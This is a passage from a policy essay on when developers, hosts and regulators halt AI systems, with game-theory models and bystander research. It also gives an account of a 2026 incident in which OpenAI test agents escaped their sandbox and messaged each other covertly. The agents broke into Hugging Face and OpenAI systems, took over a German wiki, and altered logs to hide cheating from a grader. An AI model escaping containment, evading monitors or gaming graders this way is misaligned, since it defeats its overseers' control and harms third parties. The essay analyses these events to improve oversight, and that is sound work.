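Suppose the parties then agree on a shared threshold of 7.5, the average of the three. The chance that nobody halts rises to 0.933³, or about 81 percent. The party with the lowest threshold was the most likely to halt, and the agreement makes it less likely to do so. This outweighs the effect on the party that started at 8, which is now more likely to halt. In this example, a shared threshold has to be below about 7.4 to make a halt more likely than the three separate thresholds do.

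| Thresholds | Chance that nobody halts at severity 6 | Chance of a needless halt at severity 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 7.5 and 8 | 77% | 0.2% |
| Shared, 7.5 | 81% | 0.07% |
| Shared, 6 | 12.5% | 6.7% |

A shared threshold of 6 cuts the chance that nobody halts the system to 12.5 percent, but makes needless halts far more common. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how common minor incidents are. If incidents of severity 4 are about ten times as common as those of severity 6, the lower threshold adds roughly one needless halt for every additional necessary one. That could be acceptable for a break-in at a hospital, but less so if each halt cuts off thousands of businesses.

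When any party can halt a system alone, the lowest threshold most influences whether it is halted. Companies respond to reporting laws in a similar way. When New York's original rules were stricter than California's, JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* said companies might design their procedures around New York's. A company that has to satisfy both laws gains little from the laxer one.

Even if agreeing on a criterion doesn't lower the thresholds, it can still help by covering harms that some parties ignore. A party that doesn't count financial losses will never halt a system because of them. If only the party with the threshold of 8 counted them, the chance that nobody halted the system at severity 6 would be about 98 percent. If the other two also counted them, at their existing thresholds of 7 and 7.5, the chance would fall to 77 percent.

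Agreement can also help by changing what parties do once their thresholds are met. If each party then acted only half the time, because its clause made halting optional or because it was waiting for another party, the chance that nobody halted the system would be 88 percent. Making the halt compulsory would bring that back to 77 percent without changing any threshold.

#### Errors that are not independent

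It is optimistic to assume that the parties' errors are independent, because they often rely on the same evidence. A host may ask the developer how dangerous a model is, and a regulator may read the developer's test results. If the developer underestimates the danger, the others probably will too.

Correlation measures how closely the errors move together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The chance that nobody halts at severity 6 rises with it:

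| Thresholds | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7.5 and 8 | 77% | 80% | 84% |
| Shared, 7.5 | 81% | 85% | 93% |
| Shared, 6 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |

Three parties that share a threshold and make identical errors are no better than one, because they all halt the system or all fail to halt it. The lower threshold still helps a lot, but half of the serious incidents continue, compared with an eighth when the errors are independent. Nobody knows how closely the estimates of real developers, hosts and regulators agree, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction of the effect. A host or regulator with its own source of evidence therefore probably adds more protection than one that relies on the developer's.

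### The unilateralist's curse

Letting any party act alone can also cause too many halts. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any of several people can take an action that affects everyone. They all want what is best for the group, but their estimates of the action's value contain errors. If the action is harmful, the person who overestimates its value the most may still take it. This becomes more likely as the number of people who can act alone grows, a problem known as the "unilateralist's curse".

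If the true value of the action is *V*, each of *N* people has an independent error, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*, then the chance that somebody wrongly takes a harmful action is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

With the same bell curve as before and a harmful action of value −1, one person acting alone makes the mistake about 16 percent of the time. With four people, at least one of them makes it about half the time.

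The paper also covers cases in which any one person can spoil an activity that needs everyone's cooperation. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. A hosted AI system is a fairly good example, since it needs both the developer and the host to keep it running, so the more pessimistic of the two can stop it. The 6.7 percent chance of a needless halt in the three-party model comes from this curse. With ten parties instead of three, at a threshold of 6, the chance would be about 21 percent.

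As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each person becomes less willing to act alone. People could share their evidence and reasoning first, though this may be slow, and they may still disagree. They could also allow for the curse without talking, by each asking what the action would be worth if their own estimate were the most extreme in the group. In one version of the model, the action's possible values also follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the best threshold for acting is 0.54 with two people and 1 with four. By the same reasoning, a shared halting threshold should be higher when more parties can halt a system alone.

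A host that sees four other parties leave a model running has reason to think its own fears are exaggerated only if those parties have looked at the evidence. If they haven't investigated, or are waiting for someone else to act, their inaction doesn't indicate whether the model is safe.

The unilateralist's curse is probably weaker for AI halts than in the mathematical model. In the model, everyone is trying to serve the common good. Developers and hosts lose money when they halt a popular system, so they are likely to err towards keeping it running. Bostrom and colleagues also find that the problem is milder when an action can be undone, and a company can usually restore access after a false alarm. However, restoring access may not undo harm caused by the outage, for example if a hospital relied on the system.

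Critics also doubt that conformity would do more good than harm. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to the paper, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. For AI halts, the best balance depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A low threshold makes sense for briefly suspending one agent, which does little harm if it proves unnecessary, while withdrawing a model from every customer calls for a higher threshold or consultation first.

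## Why unclear criteria lead each party to wait for another

In the freight case, the warehouse company complains on Saturday to the developer, the host and the regulator. Suppose all three have the power to halt any agent that is behaving *unsafely*. Each could stop the copying, but might leave it to the others. This is deferral, where a party doesn't act because it expects another to act or thinks another is better placed to judge.

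A party may wait because it takes the others' inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong, or because it knows that something is wrong and hopes another party will take on the burden of dealing with it.

### Inaction as evidence

Suppose the host's staff think there is a 50 percent chance that the agent is doing serious harm. They notice that the developer, which knows the model better, hasn't stopped it. They believe that a developer that had investigated would halt a harmful agent 80 percent of the time and a harmless one 10 percent of the time. If the developer has investigated, the chance of serious harm falls to

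(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18,

or 18 percent, and the staff can reasonably relax. But if there is only a one in four chance that the developer has investigated, their estimate should fall only to 45 percent. Meanwhile, the developer's staff may be taking the same comfort from the host's inaction. Two companies that were both worried on Saturday morning could both be calm by the afternoon, although neither has opened a log.

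A host can learn more from a developer's inaction when the developer's criterion for halting an agent is clear. If the developer has promised to check every complaint within two hours and halt any agent that logs in without permission, then after three hours the host can infer that the developer probably found no such login. But if it has promised only to act on "unsafe" behaviour, the host can't tell whether the developer has investigated, hasn't read the complaint, or doesn't regard stealing price lists as unsafe.

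### The volunteer's dilemma

Parties may also wait when they all agree that the agent is harmful. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a game in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, but whoever volunteers gives something up. He linked it to what psychologists call "diffusion of responsibility", in which people feel less responsible for acting when others could act instead.

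In the game, each of *N* parties gains *b* if at least one of them halts the system, and any party that halts it loses a smaller amount, *c*. They all choose at the same time. A party on its own always halts the system, because *b* − *c* is positive. When there are several parties, each would prefer that another halt it, because it would then gain *b* without losing *c*.

One stable outcome is for a particular party always to halt while the others never do. There are *N* outcomes like this, one for each party, but as Diekmann (1993) points out, the parties usually can't reach one without coordinating. If nobody has settled who should act, the only stable outcome in which all the parties behave alike is for each to abstain with some probability *q*. That requires halting and waiting to pay equally well, or every party would choose the better option. Halting pays *b* − *c*. Waiting pays *b*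 unless the other *N* − 1 parties all wait too, which has probability *q*^(*N*−1). Therefore

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)), which gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)).

The probability that all *N* parties abstain and nobody halts the system is *q*^*N* = (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)). The table shows the results when a party that halts the system loses a quarter of what each party gains from the halt.

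| Parties able to halt | Chance that each abstains | Chance that nobody halts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 6.25% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 71% | 18% |
| 10 | 86% | 21% |

Going from two parties to three doubles the chance that nobody halts the system. The parties don't gain by sharing the burden, because each party's expected payoff is *b* − *c*, the same as if it acted alone.

Changing some of the rules makes little difference. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, showed that inaction becomes more likely as the group grows even if only one of the volunteers has to do the work. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, describes a version in which the parties can see each other's choices and have to decide how long to hold out as the harm from delay builds up. This version is closer to the freight case, where the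 developer can find out that the program is still running. However, inaction can become less likely as the group grows if acting is a small burden and becomes a much smaller one as more parties join in.

In the basic game, every party knows that a halt is worthwhile. An unclear criterion makes the problem worse by leaving open who should act and by reducing the benefit each party expects. If the three parties think there is only a 50 percent chance that the agent is harmful, the expected benefit halves, *c*/*b* rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and the chance that nobody halts the agent rises from 12.5 percent to about 35 percent. A party on its own would still halt it, because the expected benefit would still be twice the cost.

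### Experiments on the number of bystanders

The best-known evidence for diffusion of responsibility comes from Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They recruited 72 students at New York University for what seemed to be a discussion of personal problems. Each student sat alone in a room and heard the other participants over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, including one of a student who seemed to have a seizure and begged for help. Only the victim's microphone was on, so the real participant couldn't know what anyone else was doing.

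When students thought that only they could hear the seizure, 85 percent reported it before the victim's voice cut off. The share fell to 62 percent when they thought one other person was listening, and to 31 percent when they thought four others were. The average response time rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. Many of the students who didn't report the seizure had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Darley and Latané thought that they were still undecided. Students in the larger groups said that the others hadn't affected them, so asking a company's staff whether they were waiting for someone else may not reveal much.

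The main result has held up well. According to Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida found that people helped more often when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a modest effect. Newspaper reports that 38 people had witnessed the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 without helping prompted the research. Those reports were wrong, but the experiments don't depend on them.

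The more serious challenge is that a victim may be about as likely to get help from a group as from one person, because each member is less likely to help but there are more of them. If each of five bystanders has a 31 percent chance of responding, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 percent, which is almost the same as the chance that a lone bystander responds. Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, corrected an arithmetical error in the 1981 review and found that when bystanders couldn't see each other, at least one person helped in an estimated 89 percent of groups, while 82 percent of people on their own helped. This contradicts the volunteer's dilemma, which predicts that larger groups are more likely to do nothing.

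The results were less favourable when bystanders could see or talk to each other. A simple comparison in the 1981 review favoured people on their own, while Stalder's analysis by group size found no clear relationship. Bystanders in separate rooms can hope that someone else will act, but they can't be reassured by seeing others stay calm. This suggests that the greater danger in AI incidents may be that each company treats the others' inaction as evidence that nothing is wrong, though the studies differed in other ways that could explain the result.

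A group that eventually helps can still be slow to do so. Darley and Latané calculated that a victim had about a 50 percent chance of receiving help within 45 seconds when there was one bystander, but almost no chance when there were five. After the first minute, the chances were high in both cases. A similar delay could matter a lot when an AI agent is copying files.

### Experiments on ambiguity

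Bystanders may fail to help because the group is larger or because the emergency is less clear, and an unclear halting criterion is more like an unclear emergency. In 1972 the psychologists Russell Clark and Larry Word had students overhear a maintenance worker fall in the next room. Every student helped when he cried out in pain, whether they were alone or in a group, but students helped only about 30 percent of the time when he didn't cry out. In 1974 they faked an electrical accident and again found that people helped more when the emergency was clear.

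An explicit request also makes help more likely. In a similar experiment, 81 percent of students helped an injured workman who called for help, but only 29 percent helped one who groaned. The students' estimates of his pain didn't explain the gap. The warehouse company might therefore do better to ask the host to stop a particular program than to describe suspicious activity and leave the host to interpret it.

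Ambiguity can also increase the effect of group size. *Helping as a Function of Number of Bystanders and Ambiguity of Emergency* (Solomon, Solomon and Stone, 1978) reports this effect in one field study and three laboratory studies, and also found that people helped less overall when the emergency was more ambiguous. Fischer and colleagues found a weaker bystander effect in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise them faster. When a small man became violent towards a woman in one of Peter Fischer's experiments, reported by The Psychologist, 50 percent of participants on their own went to help her, but only 6 percent of those with another person did. When the man was large, the figures were 44 and 40 percent.

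An emergency can be dangerous without being clear, so that experiment doesn't isolate the effect of clarity. Still, the evidence as a whole suggests that making an emergency easier to recognise would help even if the number of parties stayed the same. A criterion such as *logged in without permission* might make it easier to recognise for an engineer who would otherwise have to decide whether copying price lists was unsafe.

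### Games with a known or uncertain threshold

Economists have tested a different kind of uncertainty, in which people know that too little effort will cause a disaster but don't know how much is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students in Germany play in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid each player in the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15. Before buying, players could propose a group target and pledge an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

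When players knew that the group needed 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, including all ten that didn't know how large the loss would be. When players knew only that the group needed somewhere between 100 and 200, none of 20 groups did. Players who knew only the range proposed higher targets but bought about half as many chips. Where the loss was fixed, 98 percent of players who knew the threshold bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with 18 percent of those who didn't know it.

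Incentives explain much of this. If the group is one chip short of a known threshold, buying that chip for €1 saves the buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip reduces the chance of a loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Adding the €0.05 that every chip pays each player, the buyer gets back €0.20. Each player would therefore rather someone else bought the chip, even though it is worth €2 to the ten players together.

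In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much uncertainty makes cooperation collapse, using 500 students and five ranges for the tipping point. Contributing a €1 chip returns €15 divided by the width of the range, plus €0.05, so the chip pays for itself only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips.

| Chips needed | Buyer's return on a €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
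|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05, if it completes the total | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removed most of the uncertainty, but still no group reached safety. If halting criteria work similarly, making them slightly less vague could achieve very little. The results for the known threshold and the widest range exactly match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same groups and shouldn't count as a replication.

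A different game provides better evidence of replication. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, had 180 students play in groups of six over ten rounds. Each student started with €40 and stood to lose 90 percent of whatever remained if the group contributed too little. Groups contributed €121 on average when they knew they needed €120. The average fell to €101 when the threshold could be anything from €0 to €240 with known odds, and to €83 when players didn't know the odds either.

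The drop to €101 may not be a failure to cooperate, because the best total for the group under those odds was only €100. The conditions behind the further drop to €83 are closer to those facing AI companies, which don't know the odds of a catastrophe, but that drop was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for how each group had started. Early contributions predicted later ones much better than proposals did. This suggests that one AI developer's costly pause could encourage others more than another joint declaration would.

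In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell repeated the known-threshold and known-odds games with new participants in Australia. Average contributions were $119 and $101 respectively, close to the German results. In two further versions, players learned halfway through that the range of possible thresholds was narrower than they had thought. Narrowing it to $108 to $132 raised the average to $124, but narrowing it to $84 to $156 raised it only to $109, which wasn't a clear improvement.

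These games fit some AI halts better than others. In them, many parties' contributions add up to a total, much as many developers might have to slow down to reduce an industry-wide risk. One party can halt the freight agent alone, so the volunteer's dilemma is a better model for that case. The threshold in the games also doesn't depend on what the players agree. Developers could all agree to pause at a certain level of hacking ability without knowing whether disaster begins above or below it. Barrett and Dannenberg make this point about climate negotiations, in which countries agreed on a limit of 2°C in 2009 but then pledged too little to meet it.

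### Companies and agencies compared with students

A host and a developer should be less likely than students to wait for each other. They usually know each other, and Fischer and colleagues found a weaker bystander effect when bystanders weren't strangers. The two companies can call each other to ask whether anyone has investigated. They can also agree in advance who will act, which Diekmann's players can't do. A contract that required the host to suspend any agent that broke into a computer, while the developer investigated the model, would largely remove the dilemma.

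Liability could help too. If each party had to pay damages equal to *b* when nobody halted a harmful system, *c*/*b* in the volunteer's dilemma would become *c*/(2*b*), and the chance that none of three parties halted would fall from 12.5 percent to 4.4 percent. If the three split one payment of *b*, the chance would fall only to 8.1 percent. But a court has to decide who should have acted, and when the criterion is vague, each company can argue that it wasn't responsible. Lawyers may also advise against a halt that could break a contract with a customer, although their standard terms already protect hosts from most such claims.

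Repeated dealings can make companies either less or more likely to wait for each other. Companies that face the same problem every month can take turns or build a reputation for acting quickly. But if the host has stopped the last five rogue agents, the developer has good reason to wait for it to stop the sixth.

Companies may defer to experts more readily than students do. Darley and Latané saw no effect when participants believed that the other listener had worked in an emergency ward, but that group had only five people. *Responsibility, norms, and helping in an emergency*, a later experiment with 179 students, found that women were slower to help when others were present, and slower still when one of the others had medical skills. They became more likely to report the emergency and less likely to help directly. Men were not slower when others were present. A host dealing with a strange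 model also has an expert to turn to, the developer, and might email it instead of suspending the agent.

A company may even wait for a party that can't act. After reporting an incident to California, New York or Illinois, a developer's staff might feel they had handed the problem over, though the decision to halt was still theirs.

The psychological evidence probably applies best to people within one company. The engineer on duty, the security team and the lawyers may all receive the same alert and each assume another is dealing with it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its own research reduces this risk, because waiting leads to a halt.

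None of these experiments involved a company deciding whether to stop an AI system, and the records of banks and hospitals are a closer comparison. The unused stops that Perez counted are consistent with deferral, but we can't tell from the count whether those parties were waiting for anyone.

### Reading a vague criterion in one's own favour

When a company doesn't halt a system, the reason is often simpler. Halting is expensive, and a vague criterion lets the company conclude that it doesn't have to. A developer that has promised to act on "severe" risk can decide that a particular risk is only moderate, and it would make the same decision even if no other party could stop the model.

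Suppose a developer is acting on its own, and its loss from a halt would be a quarter of the benefit of stopping a harmful system. It should halt if the chance of harm is above 25 percent. If a neutral expert would put that chance at 40 percent but the developer's managers persuade themselves that it is 20 percent, they will keep the model running. They do so because they have read the evidence in the way most convenient for them, not because they are relying on anybody else.

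There is some evidence that people do this. Dannenberg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who were less certain about the size of a shared resource tended to overestimate it, and so took too much. This may be due to optimism or self-interest, or people may simply confuse a wide range of possible sizes with a large average size, which doesn't involve self-interest. Dannenberg and colleagues also note that cooperation can collapse without any such bias, because each player gains by leaving the cost to others.

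Deferral and self-serving interpretation need different remedies. If the host is waiting for the developer, making the host responsible should help even if the criterion stays vague. If the host is interpreting *unsafe* to suit itself, making it responsible won't help much, and sharpening the criterion or letting someone with less to lose decide would work better. Comparing incidents in which only one party could have halted the system with similar incidents in which several could have would be one way to tell the two apart. If parties that had to decide alone halted just as rarely, deferral would be a poor explanation.

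OpenAI's pause in August 2026 shows that a company with little reason to wait for others doesn't always interpret uncertain evidence in its own favour. But OpenAI had a written threshold to apply, and the public was watching its decision closely after the Hugging Face break-in.

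## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, so OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, also took part.

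OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs three times before the break-in began on 11 July. Most of what outsiders know about their response comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

### The warnings before the break-in

In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. These observations didn't lead to a halt. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response.

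On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents probing its internal research network. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were leaving each other messages. They advised that stopping the run was "not required". The technical report gives no reason for this advice. The staff may have thought the hacking was part of the agents' task, because ExploitGym is a hacking test.

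The halting criterion OpenAI had published, the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework, was little help because it doesn't specify whether an on-call engineer should stop a test in which agents are ignoring their restrictions. OpenAI also had an internal plan for AI safety incidents, but added a procedure for misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) only after the break-in.

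Late on 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the internal service they had been using to communicate. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

The leaders handling the July incident didn't know that the agents had been communicating, or understand why it mattered. Other OpenAI staff had seen the messages in late May and again on 27 June, but the information hadn't reached the leaders. They apparently treated the problem as a broken server and restarted the tests once they had repaired it.

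The agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank CEP, Anselm Küsters argues that fixing a particular flaw is no longer enough, because a model may find another route to the same behaviour. A criterion for restarting a test therefore needs to cover the agents' behaviour as well as the flaw they used.

### From the break-in to the shutdown

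Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and disclosed it on 16 July. The attack on its own systems was enough to justify acting, without a test of dangerous capabilities. Hugging Face could shut the agents out but couldn't stop the models, which were running on OpenAI's machines. Its disclosure didn't identify OpenAI as the source.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, Hugging Face reported that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. If Hugging Face had already found that name by the 17th, the two companies could have made the connection three days sooner by comparing evidence.

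Meanwhile, the agents had begun targeting OpenAI's own network. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual account activity, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. During those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys.

OpenAI's staff stopped the runs because of what the agents were doing inside OpenAI on 19 July. They didn't yet know that their models had attacked another company. Agents had also been misbehaving inside OpenAI on 27 June, and no published criterion had changed between the two dates. But the activity on 19 July was more serious, and staff may also have been more cautious after the events of 5 July.

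On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all, linked its models to the break-in and told Hugging Face. It disclosed its involvement publicly the next day. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down everything using the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. But on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the family.

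OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, arguing that the version on sale has safeguards that the tested version lacked. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

The Critical level seems to have played no part in these halts. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts thought the attack showed OpenAI's models had reached that level. OpenAI (2026) said on 28 July that it would conduct a Preparedness Framework review after completing its investigation. In September it described GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level, which implies that it never rated the July research model Critical.

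Hosts' contracts played little part either. OpenAI found that the agents had used accounts on four other online services during the attack. Under terms like those of AWS, a host could suspend such an account immediately if it noticed the misuse, but OpenAI reported finding the misuse in its own review, after the attack was over.

### The limits of the outside investigation

METR, an AI testing organisation, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven questions agreed with the company. None of the questions was about how OpenAI had responded to the alerts.

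OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. That period includes the alert of 27 June, but almost all the records that the investigators read were from 7 July or later. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers but couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own staff. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR said that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

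METR wasn't asked to confirm OpenAI's technical report and didn't see it before publication. The security firm CrowdStrike checked some of OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist the company's lawyers. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why the tests continued. That account is fairly believable where it is embarrassing, since a company has little reason to invent a decision not to stop, but OpenAI's estimates of how well its new safeguards would have worked deserve more doubt.

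A full investigation would take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR says investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, which they couldn't do in this case.

### Why OpenAI didn't halt the tests sooner

| Date | What staff had noticed | Main reason for the delay |
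|---|---|---|
| Late May | Messages between agents and forbidden internet access | The warning didn't reach the leaders who later needed it |
| 27 June | Agents probing the network during a test | Staff judged that a halt wasn't required |
| 7 July | Administrator-level control of an internal service | Leaders restarted the tests without knowing that agents had been communicating |
| 8 to 19 July | Nothing that linked the break-in to OpenAI's tests | Monitors of the models' reasoning weren't running on these tests |
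| 19 July | Unusual account activity | Staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs |

The decision of 27 June is the best evidence that unclear criteria contributed to the incident. Staff knew that agents were getting around their restrictions, but OpenAI had published no rule on whether that was enough to stop a test. A rule such as *Pause any test in which agents get around their restrictions* would have settled the question. But staff may have misapplied a clear internal rule, or underestimated the agents.

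The restart on 7 July was probably a more harmful mistake. The tests had already stopped, so keeping them off for another week would have caused little disruption. The break-in began four days after they resumed. The main cause was that information hadn't reached the decision-makers. A clearer criterion could have helped indirectly, because staff are more likely to pass on a warning when a rule requires it.

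After the restart, poor detection was the main problem. OpenAI already used software to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident.

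Küsters also warns that a signal that is obvious in one record may be hard to use when monitoring millions. Suppose 100 of a million test records show serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 99 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It would raise 99 genuine alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Staff investigating about ten false alarms for every real one might start to dismiss alarms too quickly.

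Poor judgment and poor communication explain the delay before July better than poor detection does, because OpenAI staff had seen the agents' messages in late May and on 27 June. Before OpenAI disclosed this in its technical report, Küsters had blamed poor detection for this delay too, writing that only the outage had revealed the agents' activity, after about two months.

There is little sign that any party was waiting for another to act. Hosts and regulators didn't know that OpenAI's tests had gone wrong, so OpenAI had no reason to expect them to act or to be reassured when they didn't. The OpenAI team that saw the agents' messages in May may have assumed that somebody else was dealing with them, but OpenAI hasn't said so. All three security alerts came at a weekend, though OpenAI hasn't said whether staffing affected its response.

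### Whether state law required a report

Of the three state reporting laws, only California's was in force in July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That claim is too broad, because the exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym is designed to measure hacking.

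Arnold and Llerena also doubt that California's law required a report, but for other reasons. The attack injured nobody and caused limited financial damage, so only the law's deception category could apply. When they wrote in July, they couldn't tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means of passing the test. They thought the hardest condition to meet was showing "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the incident was much less severe than the disasters the law describes.

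OpenAI's August report strengthened the case for a duty to report, because it disclosed that models had sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader. California could argue that the grader was part of OpenAI's controls and that the models used deception to subvert them. OpenAI could reply that a grader only marks a test, and that the company found little evidence of models trying to deceive human reviewers.

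The condition about catastrophic risk also looks easier to meet than it did in July. The incident was the kind of unsupervised cyberattack that the law describes, and OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". But people can reasonably disagree about whether it made an attack large enough to count as catastrophic under the law more likely. It remains doubtful whether there is a duty to report the incident.

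If OpenAI had to report, and the 15 days began on 20 July, its deadline was 4 August. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, so officials had heard about the attack. But Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so a report could have left out the decision of 27 June. The public learned of that decision only because OpenAI chose to publish a much longer account.

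Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that it was still strong but that legislators had more to do.

### The dispute over EU law

Legal experts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack under the EU AI Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that the incident was reportable, but warn that future ones may not be. OpenAI did disclose the attack to the AI Office.

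Küsters thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55's duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI was testing its main model internally and had never released it.

GPT-5.6 Sol complicates this argument because OpenAI was selling a version of it. If the duty applies because of that model, it depends on a small part of the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, put GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5 percent in a post with the same title as METR's report. If the research model had acted alone, the case for a duty would have been weaker, although the harm would have been almost the same. A reporting criterion that depends on which models took part is a poor way to learn about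 dangerous tests, especially since developers test their most capable models before releasing them.

Even if the Act covers the test, the attack counts as a serious incident only if it caused one of four harms. Nobody died, and Hugging Face isn't obviously critical infrastructure. Serious harm to property seems the closest fit, but it is unclear whether stolen data and a compromised computer system qualify.

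The European Commission is acting as though the Act gives it some authority over the case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. In Anthropic's case, a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

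The Commission was still gathering information in late November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their safety practices. Several campaign groups want it to be prepared to impose fines and even remove models from the market. The companies' answers may improve the record of what happened, but the Commission's questions came months after the only decisions that could have prevented the break-in.

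### The report on the German wiki

In September, outside researchers disclosed that OpenAI agents had earlier in the year taken over DSEwiki, a little-used German website for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents used the site to communicate with one another and left about 18,000 messages there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026).

OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. Its leaders had known about it for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. On 7 September, a Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had filed an incident report, as quoted in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the Act's requirement to report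 "without undue delay".

It is also unclear which duty OpenAI was fulfilling. The agents stole nothing from the site and caused no measurable harm. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice has no deadline for such an event. OpenAI promised to publish its own framework for disclosing such incidents.

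A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI didn't file a formal report on a separate security incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI. The company may have had good reasons for treating the two incidents differently, but outsiders can't tell what threshold it applied.

### OpenAI's revised response plan

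OpenAI's August report promises to add three elements that were missing or unclear in July.

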